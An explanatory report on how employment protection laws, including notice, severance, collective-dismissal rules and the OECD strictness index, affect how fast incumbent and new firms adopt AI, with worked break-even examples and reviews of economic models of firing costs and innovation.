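# How employment protection laws shape which firms adopt AI and how fast

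## What job protection laws make costly when a firm adopts AI

Employment protection legislation (EPL) is the set of rules on when, how and at what cost an employer may dismiss workers or hire them on temporary contracts. Most rich countries have such rules, but they vary widely. An American employer can usually dismiss an office worker at once and pay nothing, while a Dutch employer needs the approval of a public agency or a court. Economists have long disagreed about how these rules affect employment and productivity. That debate now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because software that drafts, codes, translates or answers customers changes how many people a firm wants and for which tasks.

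The firing cost is everything a dismissal costs the employer: notice, severance, procedure, delay and the risk of losing in court. Some economists expect a high firing cost to slow the spread of a useful technology. Others expect it to change the technology's direction or even speed its spread, because a firm can stop using a machine without giving notice. Trade unions tend to answer that capital markets and public research money matter far more.

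Governments deliberately make dismissal costly. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives two aims, which are to protect workers from arbitrary dismissal and to make firms carry part of the social cost. When a firm lets someone go, the state loses tax revenue and pays benefits, and the worker may lose health and job-specific skills. Firms don't bear these losses unless the law makes them. *Employment Protection Works* (2026), by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, adds the aims of keeping incomes steady and offsetting employers' stronger bargaining position. The rules can also help people find new work. Georgieff cites Swedish evidence that longer notice led to less time without a job and higher pay afterwards.

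If the cost of firing a worker roughly matched the losses that the layoff imposes on everyone other than the firm, it would stop only the automation that is profitable because others bear the cost of unemployment. Georgieff worries about firing costs above that level, where the rules hold back hiring, job changes and new technology. Much of the disagreement over AI and job protection is about whether a given country's firing costs are above or below that level.

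### The rules that make up a firing cost

Where the law requires a valid reason for dismissal, the reason can concern the worker, such as poor performance, or the business, such as a lack of work. Dismissing someone because software has taken over their tasks falls into the second group. Judges in some countries can reject a business reason only if it is false or patently irrational, while judges in others can ask whether the firm had an operational need to cut the job. The law may also require the employer to try a transfer or retraining first, or to offer help with job search, priority in later hiring, or a social plan, which is a package for the affected workers that management works out with their representatives.

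Notice and severance increase with a worker's years of service. Across the OECD in 2025, notice averaged 1.3 months and severance 1.1 months of pay for someone with four years in the job, though the range was from nothing in the United States to six months in Türkiye. Georgieff's ratios imply a combined total of about 6.5 months after twenty years of service and a little over one month after nine months. A firm that replaces twenty-year veterans with AI therefore owes nearly six times as much statutory notice and severance per worker as a firm that replaces recent recruits.

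Stricter rules apply to collective dismissals in 31 of the 36 countries that Georgieff compares. Almost all of these countries require the employer to consult a third party or obtain its permission, and the average wait before the employer can give notice rises from 9 days for individual dismissals to 30 for collective ones. Automating a department makes several workers redundant at once, and in a third of OECD countries ten or fewer dismissals in a month are enough to trigger the collective rules.

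A dismissed worker can also go to court, which makes the cost of a dismissal hard to predict. According to *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026), a briefing on Germany by the law firm CMS, a German court that finds the grounds insufficient declares the dismissal invalid. The job then continues, and the employer owes wages for the whole period of the case. Few workers return to their jobs, however. KfW Research's *Chance arbeitsrechtliche Flexibilität* (2026), from the German state development bank, reports that more than 80% of dismissal cases in German labour courts in 2024 ended in a settlement, usually with a payment to the worker. German law gives no general right to severance, so the two sides negotiate knowing that the worker could be reinstated, and proceedings last more than seven months on average.

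EPL also limits temporary contracts. About half of OECD countries let a firm use a fixed-term contract only if it can show a reason, such as seasonal work or a temporary rise in workload. Most countries cap the total length of successive contracts, at 41 months on average. In every country Georgieff covers, employers can let a contract lapse at its end date with few or no restrictions. Ending it early is usually at least as hard as dismissing a permanent employee, so employers wait for it to expire.

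### How the OECD scores the rules

Most international comparisons rest on an index that the OECD has published since the early 1990s. It runs from 0, the least restrictive, to 6. For permanent staff the OECD first scores individual dismissals under four headings of equal weight: procedure, notice and severance, the legal framework for unfair dismissal, and the enforcement of that framework. Severance counts slightly more than notice, on the reasoning that a worker under notice still produces something. A second score covers the dismissal of 10, 45 and 120 people within one month. The overall score combines the two:

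overall score = 5/7 × individual dismissals + 2/7 × collective dismissals

The individual score gives equal weight to personal and economic grounds, while collective dismissals are always economic. Economic grounds, which would include dismissals due to AI, therefore make up 9/14 of the total, or almost two-thirds. A separate index, also scored from 0 to 6, covers temporary contracts.

The 2025 edition describes the law as of 1 January that year. Each country's position below comes from Georgieff, except Germany's, which comes from Apollo Academy's *It is easier to fire and hire workers in the US* (2024), an asset manager's chart of the previous edition. Germany's position has probably changed little since then, because it is not among the six countries Georgieff lists as having reformed dismissal rules for permanent staff after 2019.

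| Country | Standing on permanent staff | A rule behind the cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Among the least strict | No statutory notice pay or severance |
| Denmark | Low for individual dismissals | The worker alone must prove that a dismissal was unfair |
| Germany | Somewhat above the OECD average | An invalid dismissal leaves the job in existence |
| Spain | Upper half | Severance is due even when some fixed-term contracts end |
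| Italy | Strict | An unfair dismissal costs 6 to 36 months' pay |
| Netherlands | Upper half | A public agency or court must approve dismissals in advance |

Small differences between countries' scores mean little, Georgieff warns, because the OECD converts mostly qualitative information into numbers. A country's total can also combine high scores on some components with low scores on others. The United States, for instance, scores high on enforcement because workers who do have a contractual claim may have years to bring it (four in California, six in New York), but hardly any employer would consider the country strict for that reason.

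The index covers court rulings, national and sectoral collective agreements, and some features of enforcement, such as who bears the burden of proof. It omits access to labour courts, the length of proceedings, company-level agreements, small firms and the public sector. The most problematic omission for studying AI adoption is negotiated payoffs. The OECD records whether a worker who agrees to leave can draw unemployment benefit, but not what the firm pays for the agreement. These payments can far exceed the statutory amounts. Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, puts the cost of a Dutch restructuring at about 2.6 years' salary per affected worker.

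The index shows that in the decade after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, many governments loosened the rules for permanent staff and left those for temporary contracts largely unchanged. From 2019 to 2025, many substantially tightened the temporary rules, while almost none significantly cut protection for permanent staff. Greece is the exception, having let courts award compensation on a fixed scale instead of reinstatement. The temporary index rose markedly in Australia, Japan, Mexico, Norway and Spain. It fell in Italy and the Netherlands, though both had adopted reforms in the opposite direction at about the same time.

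After Spain's 2022 labor reform, the share of employees on permanent contracts rose from about 74% at the end of 2021 to 84% in early 2024. The reform did not make permanent staff harder to dismiss, but employers considering AI now face firing costs for more of their workforce.

### Small firms and new recruits

Many of these rules do not cover every worker. Germany's general dismissal law applies only after six months' service and only in organisations that normally employ more than ten people (the government also plans a severance option for high earners). According to Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, smaller employers must still show a minimum of social consideration when choosing whom to dismiss for operational reasons, and special protection for particular groups still applies. But a German start-up with nine employees can replace three of them with software at far less legal risk than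 a company with ninety.

Thresholds elsewhere vary. In Italy, stricter rules begin above 15 employees. In Britain, a law passed at the end of 2025 cuts the service workers need before they can claim unfair dismissal from two years to six months (Reason 2026). The OECD index is a poor guide to exemptions by size. Where rules differ between firms, it averages over companies of 35, 150 and 350 employees, so a country can score as strict even if its smallest firms are nearly exempt.

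### Dual labour markets and flexicurity

A dual labour market is split between well-protected permanent employees and weakly protected temporary ones. It tends to arise where permanent staff are costly to dismiss and temporary contracts are easy to use, because firms then rely on temporary staff for flexibility. TUAC argues that the gap between the two kinds of contract causes the split, rather than the level of protection, and would close the gap by restricting temporary work instead of weakening permanent contracts. Georgieff agrees that strict dismissal rules call for strict limits on temporary hiring, but doubts that the limits always work. Spain's were already fairly tight before 2022, yet about a quarter of its employees were on temporary contracts. A wide gap does not always lead to heavy use of temporary work either, since Latvian law treats the two groups very differently and only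 2.4% of the country's employees have fixed-term contracts.

In a dual labour market, a firm that adopts AI can cut staff at almost no cost by letting temporary contracts run out. The workers with the least protection then lose their jobs, whether or not their work is what the software does best.

Flexicurity is the Danish combination of easy dismissal, generous unemployment benefits and active help in finding work. It aims to protect a person's ability to earn a living rather than a particular job. Canton, an economist at the European Commission, sees it as a way of moving part of the risk of technological change from individual firms to society, which lowers the cost of reorganising. Society then has to pay for the benefits and training, and KfW Research advises against the model for Germany at present because this would push up either payroll charges or the federal budget.

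### Six ways to bring in AI

Firing costs affect AI adoption only to the extent that adoption requires someone to leave. For example, an insurer with forty claims handlers might be considering a new system that can do half of their work. As an incumbent, an established firm that already employs people to do the work, it has several ways to proceed.

It can dismiss twenty people. Here it pays the full firing cost, and in many countries it also crosses the threshold for collective dismissal.

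The firm can wait for attrition, shrinking the workforce by not replacing people who quit or retire. It pays no severance, but it keeps paying wages for work that the AI system could do. Halving the team takes between six and seven years if a tenth of the handlers leave each year, and more than thirteen if a twentieth do. Strict EPL also slows attrition, because dismissal rules reduce voluntary quits as well as layoffs. Workers with long service have more to lose by moving.

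Retraining and redeploying the twenty avoids the firing cost, and the law may oblige the insurer to consider it before any dismissal. EPL therefore makes this option cheaper relative to dismissal, though the firm still needs other useful work for the people it keeps. Canton stresses that adopting AI often means reassigning tasks and changing how the organisation runs, even when nobody leaves. In Germany, a separate body of law gives works councils, which staff elect, an enforceable say over technical systems capable of monitoring employees. CMS, which advises employers, describes significant delays to AI projects as a result. These delays would occur even if dismissal cost nothing, so slow adoption in German firms is not by itself evidence about firing costs.

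A growing insurer could keep all forty handlers and stop hiring. It would incur no firing costs and would avoid the possible future cost of dismissing new permanent employees. In this case, employment protection law mildly encourages automation. Displacement, the loss of work to a technology, then falls on people who were never hired and so have no dismissal to contest.

The insurer might instead buy claims handling from a contractor that uses AI, or move the work to a subsidiary abroad. Either choice largely avoids the home country's EPL for new business, because ending a supply contract is a commercial matter and staff in another country come under that country's rules. The home country's EPL still applies to the forty handlers already on the payroll for existing business, and the insurer must dismiss them, redeploy them or wait for them to leave.

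Employment protection laws act as a tax on removing people who already hold protected jobs, whatever replaces them. The tax applies when a firm dismisses workers or replaces them with a contractor or a foreign site. It does not apply when a firm waits for workers to leave or moves them to other jobs, so firms do this more often. The laws also make it somewhat more attractive never to hire workers in the first place.

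A new firm starts with no staff to dismiss, so it can build its claims process around AI from the first day. Adopting the same software costs it less than it costs the incumbent, and the difference is the incumbent's entire firing cost. Canton's working paper, *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), therefore treats the arrival of new firms as a separate channel through which a technology spreads. The new firm loses this advantage as it grows. In Germany, a firm that grows past ten employees comes under the general dismissal law, and KfW Research counts this among the possible obstacles to turning a start-up into a large company.

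## Models of one firm's decision to adopt

Firing costs can make an incumbent adopt AI later than a new firm, and the length of the delay depends on how large those costs are relative to what AI would save. The simplest model compares these two amounts for a single job. More detailed models add quits, wage bargaining and uncertainty about whether the technology will work, and some of these additions reverse the result.

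### The break-even rule

An incumbent that replaces an employee with AI pays the firing cost once. Every year afterwards it saves the difference between the salary and the cost of the AI. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the firm discounts it: at a rate of 10%, 1,100 euros in a year's time are worth 1,000 euros today. The firm gains from the replacement only if

(salary − AI cost) × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r > firing cost

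where r is the discount rate and T is the number of years the system lasts.

Suppose an employee costs 60,000 euros a year, and an AI system that does the same work costs 20,000 euros a year and lasts five years. (These numbers are invented.) At a 10% discount rate, five yearly savings of 40,000 euros are worth about 151,600 euros today. If firing the employee costs 7 months' pay, or 35,000 euros, the savings far exceed the firing cost and the firm adopts. If it costs 31 months' pay, close to Canton's figure for a Dutch restructuring, the firm would pay 155,000 euros to save 151,600, so it keeps the employee. An entrant has no employee to fire, so it compares 60,000 euros with 20,000 and chooses the AI in both cases.

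The second incumbent would replace the employee, though, if the AI cost 19,100 euros a year instead of 20,000. The incumbent with the low firing cost would do so at any price below about 50,800. If the price of a five-year contract fell by half every year, it would take about 17 months to drop from 50,800 to 19,100. If it fell by a fifth every year, it would take more than four years. Both figures ignore the possibility that a firm might wait for a still lower price. When AI is getting cheaper, a high firing cost therefore delays replacement rather than preventing it, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the full cost of the AI falls, including integration and supervision as well as software.

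### Waiting for people to leave

So far the firm has had to dismiss the employee now or keep them for all five years. In practice some employees leave on their own, at no cost to the firm. If a fraction a of the staff leaves each year, the fraction remaining after t years is (1 − a)^t.

A firm will pay less to dismiss an employee who might leave anyway at no cost to the firm, because dismissal saves money only for as long as the employee would otherwise have stayed. If the employee in the example has a 10% chance of leaving at the end of each year, the expected saving from an immediate dismissal drops from 151,600 euros to about 126,700. The firm then stops dismissing when the firing cost reaches about 25 months' pay, instead of 30.

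The insurer with forty claims handlers should rely on attrition alone when dismissing staff would cost more than waiting for them to leave. At the same salary and AI cost, and if the insurer can renew the system on the same terms, waiting for twenty handlers to leave costs about 2.1 million euros in lost savings. Dismissing twenty costs 0.7 million euros at 7 months' pay each and 3.1 million at 31 months. The insurer therefore dismisses them at the lower firing cost and waits at the higher one. AI ends up doing half the work in both cases, but at 10% attrition a year, waiting takes about 6.6 years.

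### Hiring when dismissal is expensive

The same law has the opposite effect on a job that nobody holds yet. If an employer expects a 5% chance each year of having to pay 155,000 euros to dismiss a new employee, that risk adds 7,750 euros to the employee's expected annual cost, bringing it to 67,750 euros, while the AI still costs 20,000. If dismissal costs 35,000 euros, the risk adds only 1,750 euros a year.

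The table gives the highest yearly price at which a firm in the example would choose AI over a person.

| Job | Firing cost of 7 months' pay | Firing cost of 31 months' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Held by a current employee | 50,800 euros | 19,100 euros |
| New or vacant | 61,750 euros | 67,750 euros |

A fast-growing firm has many open jobs, so it may adopt AI sooner under strict rules than under loose ones. A firm with a stable workforce will usually adopt later under strict rules.

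The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of a payout. At 1%, the high firing cost adds only 1,550 euros a year to the cost of a new employee. A firm that expects AI to take over a job within a few years faces a much higher chance of a payout, so it has much more reason not to fill that job.

### When lower wages offset severance

A new employee might accept lower pay in exchange for better protection. *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (Lazear, 1990) makes the classic argument that severance pay does not affect employment in a perfectly functioning labour market. The employer cuts the starting wage by the expected value of the later payment, and the worker accepts because the expected total is unchanged. In the example, the new employee would work for 52,250 euros a year plus a 5% chance of 155,000. The employer's expected cost returns to 60,000 euros, and the extra incentive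 to choose AI disappears.

Garibaldi and Violante (2005), in *The Employment Effects of Severance Payments with Wage Rigidities*, divide the firing cost into a transfer to the worker and a tax, which goes to anyone else, such as lawyers or the state. A wage cut can offset the transfer but not the tax, because the worker gains nothing from the tax. Most economists had modelled the whole firing cost as a tax, but Garibaldi and Violante doubted this was realistic. They considered an Italian blue-collar worker with eight years' service in a firm with more than 15 employees, under the rules of the time. If a court found the dismissal unfair after a year-long case, the firm paid about 41 months' wages, two-thirds of which went to the worker. But about half of cases settled, and courts found only about half of dismissals unfair. Allowing for both, the expected cost was just under 19 months' wages,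 of which over 80% was a transfer.

The distinction also matters for people who already have jobs. Suppose the 155,000 euros in the example is all severance, and the employee expects to lose 90,000 euros by leaving. The firm won't dismiss the employee, because it would save only 151,600 euros. But it could offer the employee 120,000 euros to resign, which would leave both better off. If such deals are easy to make, a high statutory payment affects how the gains from AI are divided more than whether the firm adopts it. The payment would block adoption only where the employee's loss from leaving exceeded the firm's saving.

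Real labour markets depart from this ideal, partly because minimum wages and collective agreements can prevent an employer from lowering the starting wage. In Garibaldi and Violante's model, severance pay lowers unemployment if only the wages of established staff are rigid, but can raise it if newcomers' wages are rigid. In data on 17 OECD countries from 1960 to 2000, they found higher unemployment where strict protection was combined with centralised wage bargaining. Lazear himself interpreted the European data as showing that severance requirements reduced employment, with incumbents more likely to keep their jobs and new workers less likely to get one. These results suggest that wage adjustments only partly offset the cost of severance pay.

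AI creates a further problem for the argument. Workers hired ten years ago agreed on a wage when neither they nor their employers expected software to do the work, so their pay includes no discount for the dismissals firms are now considering.

### Firing costs under uncertainty

The break-even rule also assumes that the firm knows what it will save. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, studied a firm that doesn't know how much labour it will need. Demand for its product grows on average but moves up and down at random. The firm pays a fixed wage w, a cost H for each person it hires and a cost F for each person it dismisses, and it pays nothing when someone quits. An early version, in Bertola (1988), in *Adjustment Costs and Dynamic Factor Demands*, sets out the conditions for the best policy:

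dismiss when V falls to w/(r + δ) − F

hire when V rises to w/(r + δ) + H

V is the discounted revenue the firm expects from one more worker, and δ is the yearly rate at which people quit or retire. The term w/(r + δ) is the discounted wage bill for that worker. Between the two points, the firm neither hires nor dismisses anyone. It keeps people it would not hire today, because dismissing them costs money and demand may recover.

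In Bentolila and Bertola's model, a high firing cost, F, discourages dismissal much more than hiring. A firm pays F immediately when it dismisses someone, but when it hires someone, it pays F only if it later dismisses that person, which may be many years away or may never happen because the person leaves first. Since firing costs prevent more dismissals than hires, they slightly raise average employment in the model.

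The early version estimates the difference using firing costs after 1975 of about 11 months' wages in France, 9 in Germany, 13 in Italy and 3 in Britain. If these costs were halved, French, German and Italian firms would start dismissing workers at a workforce 33% to 36% smaller than under the full costs, for the same demand, but the point at which they start hiring would hardly change. On these estimates, firing costs give an ordinary growing firm little reason to use AI instead of hiring, but they strongly protect existing jobs.

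Bertola notes that firing costs raise average employment much more when few people quit or demand is falling, because firms are then often close to dismissing someone. Workers also tend to quit less when jobs are scarce. In his figures, yearly attrition in Italy was 14.7% before the first oil shock and 6.5% afterwards. Through attrition alone, an Italian firm would have halved its workforce in less than five years at the earlier rate and in more than ten at the later one. If AI reduces vacancies across a whole occupation, established firms that rely on attrition could face the same slowdown.

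The result on employment is less secure than the one on dismissals. In *A Model of Labour Demand with Linear Adjustment Costs*, Bentolila and Saint-Paul (1992) assumed that each productivity shock is independent of the one before. In their model, firing costs again reduced both hiring and dismissals, but could raise or lower average employment. Bentolila and Bertola's model, in which good and bad periods last longer, seems closer to the case of AI, because a firm that automates a task doesn't usually expect to need that labour again the following year.

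Neither model includes a choice of technology, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that doubts whether its AI will work. Suppose the system in the first example runs well for a year and then has an even chance of proving unusable, so that the firm has to hire someone again. The expected saving falls from 151,600 euros to about 94,000, and the incumbent now refuses to replace its employee at any firing cost above 19 months' pay. With no firing cost it would adopt despite the risk, because it would save money in the first year and could go back to a human employee if the system failed. Uncertainty and firing costs together therefore slow adoption more than either would alone. They also give an incumbent a reason to wait to see how the technology performs in other firms.

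### Safe and risky technologies

In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2016) built a model to explain why productivity in the European Union (EU) stopped catching up with the United States in the mid-1990s, when computers and the internet were spreading through business. They argue that the new technology was risky, and that risk costs firms more where they can't easily dismiss people.

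Firms in the model choose between a safe technology and a risky one, and both need workers. With the safe technology, every job produces the same amount for as long as it exists. With the risky technology, random shocks reset a job's productivity, sometimes to a much higher level and sometimes to a much lower one. After a bad shock, the firm can keep the job or pay the firing cost and close it. It closes the job when the expected future losses are as large as the firing cost.

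If dismissal is cheap, a firm benefits from more risk because it can keep the jobs that turn out well, with no limit on the gain, and quickly close the ones that turn out badly. When firing costs are high, firms keep unproductive jobs for longer, which lowers average productivity in the risky sector, and they open fewer risky jobs. The firing cost in the model is a pure tax in Garibaldi and Violante's sense, so workers can't offset it by accepting lower wages.

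In the working-paper version, Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2011) fitted the model to the United States. They classified industries as risky or safe according to how many of their workers had broadband, and chose the size and frequency of the shocks to match the spread of productivity and the rate of job loss in the data. They also inferred the firing cost from the data. If firms close their worst jobs, the lower end of the productivity distribution is missing, and the cutoff indicates how much a dismissal costs. They estimated this cost at about 1.2 months of output.

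They next raised the firing cost towards European levels and compared an economy before and after a riskier technology arrived. They modelled the change by increasing the standard deviation of the shocks from 0.5 to 0.75, on a scale where a safe job produces 1.

| Firing cost, in months of output | Risky sector's share of jobs, before and after | Output per worker, before and after | Gain from the new technology |
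|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 57% → 84% | 1.056 → 1.153 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 57% → 62% | 1.040 → 1.084 | 4.2% |
| 7 | 57% → 57% | 1.032 → 1.040 | 0.8% |

Before the new technology arrives, output per worker is only about 2% lower in the economy with the highest firing costs than in the one with the lowest. Afterwards it is about 10% lower, because the economy with the highest firing costs gains almost nothing from the technology. The published version compares firing costs of one and five months of output, instead of one and seven, and finds that productivity is about 8% lower with the higher cost. The wider gap after the technology arrives could explain why the same European laws did little harm in the 1980s and much more after 1995.

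The simulation probably exaggerates the size of the effect. It puts 84% of workers in the risky sector when firing costs are low, but the real share was nearly 60% in the United States and about 50% in the EU. The real gap was therefore around 10 percentage points, compared with 27 in the simulation.

In the working paper, Bartelsman and colleagues also test the prediction on data from 1995 to 2005. If firing costs penalise risk, the riskiest industries should employ a smaller share of workers in strict countries. As predicted, a one-point fall in the OECD index, roughly the difference between Germany and Belgium at the time, was associated with a share of total hours 0.5 percentage points higher in the riskiest industry and 0.5 points lower in the safest. The link remained when they accounted for the cost of starting a business. They also ranked the industries at random 1,200 times, and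 the estimate from the true ranking was among the largest 1% of effects.

Even so, this is a correlation between countries whose laws hardly changed during the period. Countries with strict laws may have differed in other ways that hurt risky industries in particular, such as having less venture capital.

Whether the result applies to AI depends on whether the firm hires workers to use the technology or replaces them with it. In this model, the firm hires people to use the new technology and pays the firing cost if the technology fails. A start-up that hires two hundred engineers and salespeople for an unproven AI product fits this case, and strict rules make its gamble more expensive. Under the break-even rule, AI replaces people the firm already employs, as when an insurer automates claims, so the firm pays the firing cost if the technology succeeds. An entrant that uses AI to stay very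 small faces low firing costs in either case. The model therefore better explains why countries with strict rules might have fewer companies that build AI than why their established companies might be slow to use it.

### Job security, skills and cooperation

All of these models take workers' skills and effort as given. The main counterargument is that job security improves both, and that new technology depends on them.

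A claims handler knows which old files contain errors and which customers need special treatment. This knowledge is valuable to the insurer but worth almost nothing to anyone else. An employee who expects to lose their job once the AI is running has little reason to acquire more of it, and even less reason to explain it to the people setting up the system. The employer can promise that nobody will lose their job, but can easily break that promise once the system works. A firing cost makes the promise more believable. Karabay and McLaren (2011), in *Pareto Improving Firing Costs*, similarly argue that firing costs can raise efficiency when contracts are incomplete, meaning that employer and worker can't write down and enforce everything they would like to agree on.

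Employment protection may also change the employer's incentives. Bertola cites the economist Michael Piore's argument that restrictions on dismissal lead firms to retrain and redeploy workers, and so to find more flexible ways of using them. Strict protection also reduces quits, which gives firms more reason to train their workers.

In the worked example, this could change how the firm uses AI. The firm could keep the employee and give them the AI as a tool, again for 20,000 euros a year, which pays if the tool adds more than that to the yearly value of the employee's work. With a firing cost of 31 months, replacing the employee loses money, so the firm will choose the tool whenever it adds more than 20,000 euros. With a firing cost of 7 months, replacement gains the firm about 30,800 euros a year after spreading the firing cost over five years, so the tool must add more than 50,800 euros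 to be the better choice. If the tool adds between 20,000 and 50,800 euros, the firm adopts AI under either firing cost but dismisses the employee only under the lower one. If secure employees also learn to use the tool better, some firms that would not have found AI worthwhile with a less committed workforce will adopt it under strict rules.

There is some evidence for the wider claim that job security encourages innovation. Bartelsman and colleagues cite work by Acharya and co-authors, who found more patenting in countries with strict employment protection and argued that it frees workers to take risks. They contrast this with Alesina and Zeira's finding that less regulated countries have relatively more patents in high-tech sectors. However, patents measure invention, and most firms that adopt AI use technology that others invented.

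The effect on training is also uncertain. Booth, Chen and Zoega (2000), in *Hiring and Firing*, modelled a firm that pays to train its workers but doesn't know how productive they will be. Firing costs make the firm less willing to hire and train new people, because dismissing them may be expensive if their productivity falls. As firing costs rise relative to the costs of hiring and training, the firm minds quits less. Eventually it prefers applicants who are likely to leave, and who are therefore unlikely to build up years of firm-specific knowledge. Strict rules could improve the skills of existing staff while reducing the number of newcomers who receive training.

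Job security can also make it easier for employees to resist a new system, because they risk less by refusing to use it. Whether they cooperate probably depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. A law that merely sets a price on dismissal reassures them only if the price is high enough to change the employer's decision, and in the example 7 months' pay is not high enough.

### Which assumptions decide the sign

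Whether strict firing rules speed or slow adoption depends mostly on the price of AI relative to a salary. In the example, strict rules speed adoption at a yearly price between 61,750 and 67,750 euros, because only firms with the high firing cost use AI, and only for new jobs. From 50,800 to 61,750 euros, both kinds of firm use AI for new jobs and keep their current employees. Between 19,100 and 50,800 euros, strict rules slow adoption, because only firms with the low firing cost replace current staff. Below 19,100 euros, both kinds of firm replace current staff, and the law affects only what the dismissed workers receive.

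Strict rules slow adoption over a range about five times as wide as the range over which they speed it. However, the wider range depends most on the assumption that a firm must dismiss someone to use AI. Voluntary buyouts narrow it if the worker's loss is smaller than the firm's saving. Using AI as a tool for existing staff removes the delay wherever the tool adds enough value. Attrition closes the adoption gap gradually. If 10% of workers leave each year, a firm that never dismisses anyone can have AI in 41% of the affected jobs after five years, while a firm that can dismiss workers cheaply can have it in all of them at once.

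## Models of whole markets with new and established firms

An insurer that keeps forty claims handlers because dismissing them costs too much can lose customers to a rival that never hired any. The break-even rule leaves out this competition because it takes the firm's sales, prices and wages as given. Models of whole markets let firms enter, grow, shrink and close, so the firing cost affects which firms exist as well as what each one does.

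### A tax on dismissals when firms open and close

Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, built a model in which each firm's productivity rises and falls at random and the firm chooses how many people to employ. It pays a tax on every job it cuts:

firing cost = τ × wage × max(0, last period's staff − this period's staff)

Here τ is the tax relative to the wage. A firm that closes pays the tax on its whole workforce. A new firm has no staff and owes nothing at first, but it may have to shrink or close later. New firms enter until their expected profit just covers the cost of setting up. The government returns the tax revenue to households.

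Without the tax, every firm hires until the last worker adds as much as they cost, so moving people between firms would not raise output. With the tax, firms keep too many people when their productivity falls and hire too few when it rises, as Martinez explains in *Hopenhayn & Rogerson (1993)*, a set of lecture slides on the model. Job turnover falls, and the same workforce produces less.

Hopenhayn and Rogerson fitted the model to data on how firms grow and shrink, then simulated taxes equal to six months' and one year's wages. The one-year tax lowered employment by about 2.5% and productivity by 2.1%, and it reduced households' welfare by the equivalent of more than 2% of their consumption. In Bentolila and Bertola's model of a single firm, by contrast, firing costs slightly raised average employment. Employment falls in Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model because firms' reluctance to hire outweighs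 their reluctance to dismiss, and because some people stop working when work pays less.

The welfare figure measures only the harm from the tax, because households in the model are fully insured against losing a job and so cannot benefit from job protection. The employment result is also less certain once people have to search for work. In the job-search model of *Taxes, Subsidies and Equilibrium Labor Market Outcomes*, a firing tax causes fewer people to become unemployed but keeps them unemployed for longer, so total employment can rise or fall.

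Martinez adds that firing costs matter less when a change in productivity lasts, because firms then need to adjust less often. AI that permanently takes over a task is such a change. A model built on repeated ups and downs in productivity may therefore overstate the long-run harm that firing costs do to firms adopting AI, though it provides little information about how long the adjustment takes.

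### Innovation by entrants and incumbents

Firms in Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model cannot make themselves more productive. *Barriers to Reallocation and Economic Growth* (Mukoyama and Osotimehin, 2019) lets them invest in research. Each product has a single producer, the incumbent, which can improve it. An entrant can also introduce a better version, which forces the incumbent to close.

A firing tax discourages entrants because it makes a firm more expensive to run and stops a successful one from reaching its best size. Incumbents face the same two problems, but the tax also gives them reasons to innovate. With fewer entrants, an incumbent can expect to keep its market for longer and so profit from an improvement for longer. An incumbent with too many staff has another reason to innovate, because a better product would bring in enough demand to keep them busy, and the firm would avoid the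 tax.

Mukoyama and Osotimehin fitted the model to American data and then added a tax of 3.6 months' wages, the median severance payment across countries for a supermarket cashier with ten years' service. They also tried higher taxes. The results below come from the working-paper version (Mukoyama and Osotimehin, 2018).

| Firing tax | Yearly growth | Yearly chance that an entrant takes over a product | Yearly chance that an incumbent improves its product | Jobs created per year, as a share of employment |
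|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48% | 2.65% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| 3.6 months' wages | 1.39% | 2.30% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 1 year's wages | 1.28% | 1.76% | 10.8% | 3.1% |
| 2 years' wages | 1.16% | 1.11% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Mukoyama and Osotimehin estimate that losing 0.09 percentage points of growth harms households as much as a permanent 1.6% cut in consumption, because the loss accumulates. The equivalent figure for the immediate fall in living standards is 0.9%. Most of the extra innovation by incumbents comes from the weaker threat of entry. When entry was held at its original level, their yearly chance of an improvement rose by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.7, and growth stayed at 1.48%.

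The drop of almost three-quarters in job creation seems too large for such a modest tax. In this version of the model, random shocks to a firm last only one period, so the firm has little reason to pay for an adjustment. With larger and longer-lasting shocks, job creation fell to 7.5% instead, and growth fell to 1.37%.

Whether the tax lowers growth depends on which firms produce the growth. In the table, an entrant's innovation raises a product's quality by 150% and an incumbent's by 25%, and entrants account for two-thirds of growth. Entrants get the larger improvement because other inventors cite new firms' patents about twice as often as old firms' patents. When Mukoyama and Osotimehin instead gave both kinds of firm the same 25% improvement, the 3.6-month tax raised growth slightly, to 1.51%. When only entrants could innovate, the tax lowered growth to 1.33%. The effect of strict EPL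 on the gains from AI would likewise depend on whether those gains come mostly from start-ups or from established firms.

This result applies to only some AI adoption. Innovation in the model is always product innovation, meaning a new or improved good or service, so the firm sells more and needs more people. Much AI adoption is process innovation, a new way of producing that often aims to use less labour. An overstaffed incumbent that adopts labour-saving AI has to pay the firing tax instead of escaping it. In the model, an insurer under strict rules therefore has a reason to use AI for faster decisions that attract customers, but no similar reason to use it to run the claims department with half the staff.

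### New products and mature ones

Saint-Paul (1997), in *Employment protection, international specialization, and innovation*, argues that firing costs also affect which products a country makes. New products fail more often than old ones, and when a product fails, the firm has to dismiss the people who made it. The effective yearly cost of a worker is therefore

wage × (1 + h × F)

where h is the yearly chance that the product disappears and F is the firing cost in years of pay. Take the employee from the earlier example, who earns 60,000 euros and costs 155,000 to dismiss. If they make a new product with a 20% chance of failing each year, they effectively cost 91,000 euros a year. If they make an established product with a 2% chance of failing, they cost 63,100. Without a firing cost, the figure is 60,000 in both cases.

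Once countries trade, this difference leads them to specialise. Wages settle lower in the strict country, so mature goods are cheaper to produce there, while the flexible country remains cheaper for risky new ones. Products start out in the flexible country and move to the strict one once they are safe enough.

Research follows the same pattern. In Saint-Paul's model, researchers choose between inventing new products and finding cheaper ways to make existing ones. Inventors face the added risk that someone else will find a cheaper method and take the market. Firing costs make that risk more costly, so invention always pays relatively less in the strict country, which may stop inventing completely once it trades. Saint-Paul's example of a successful European innovator is Michelin, which kept improving a well-established product, the car tyre.

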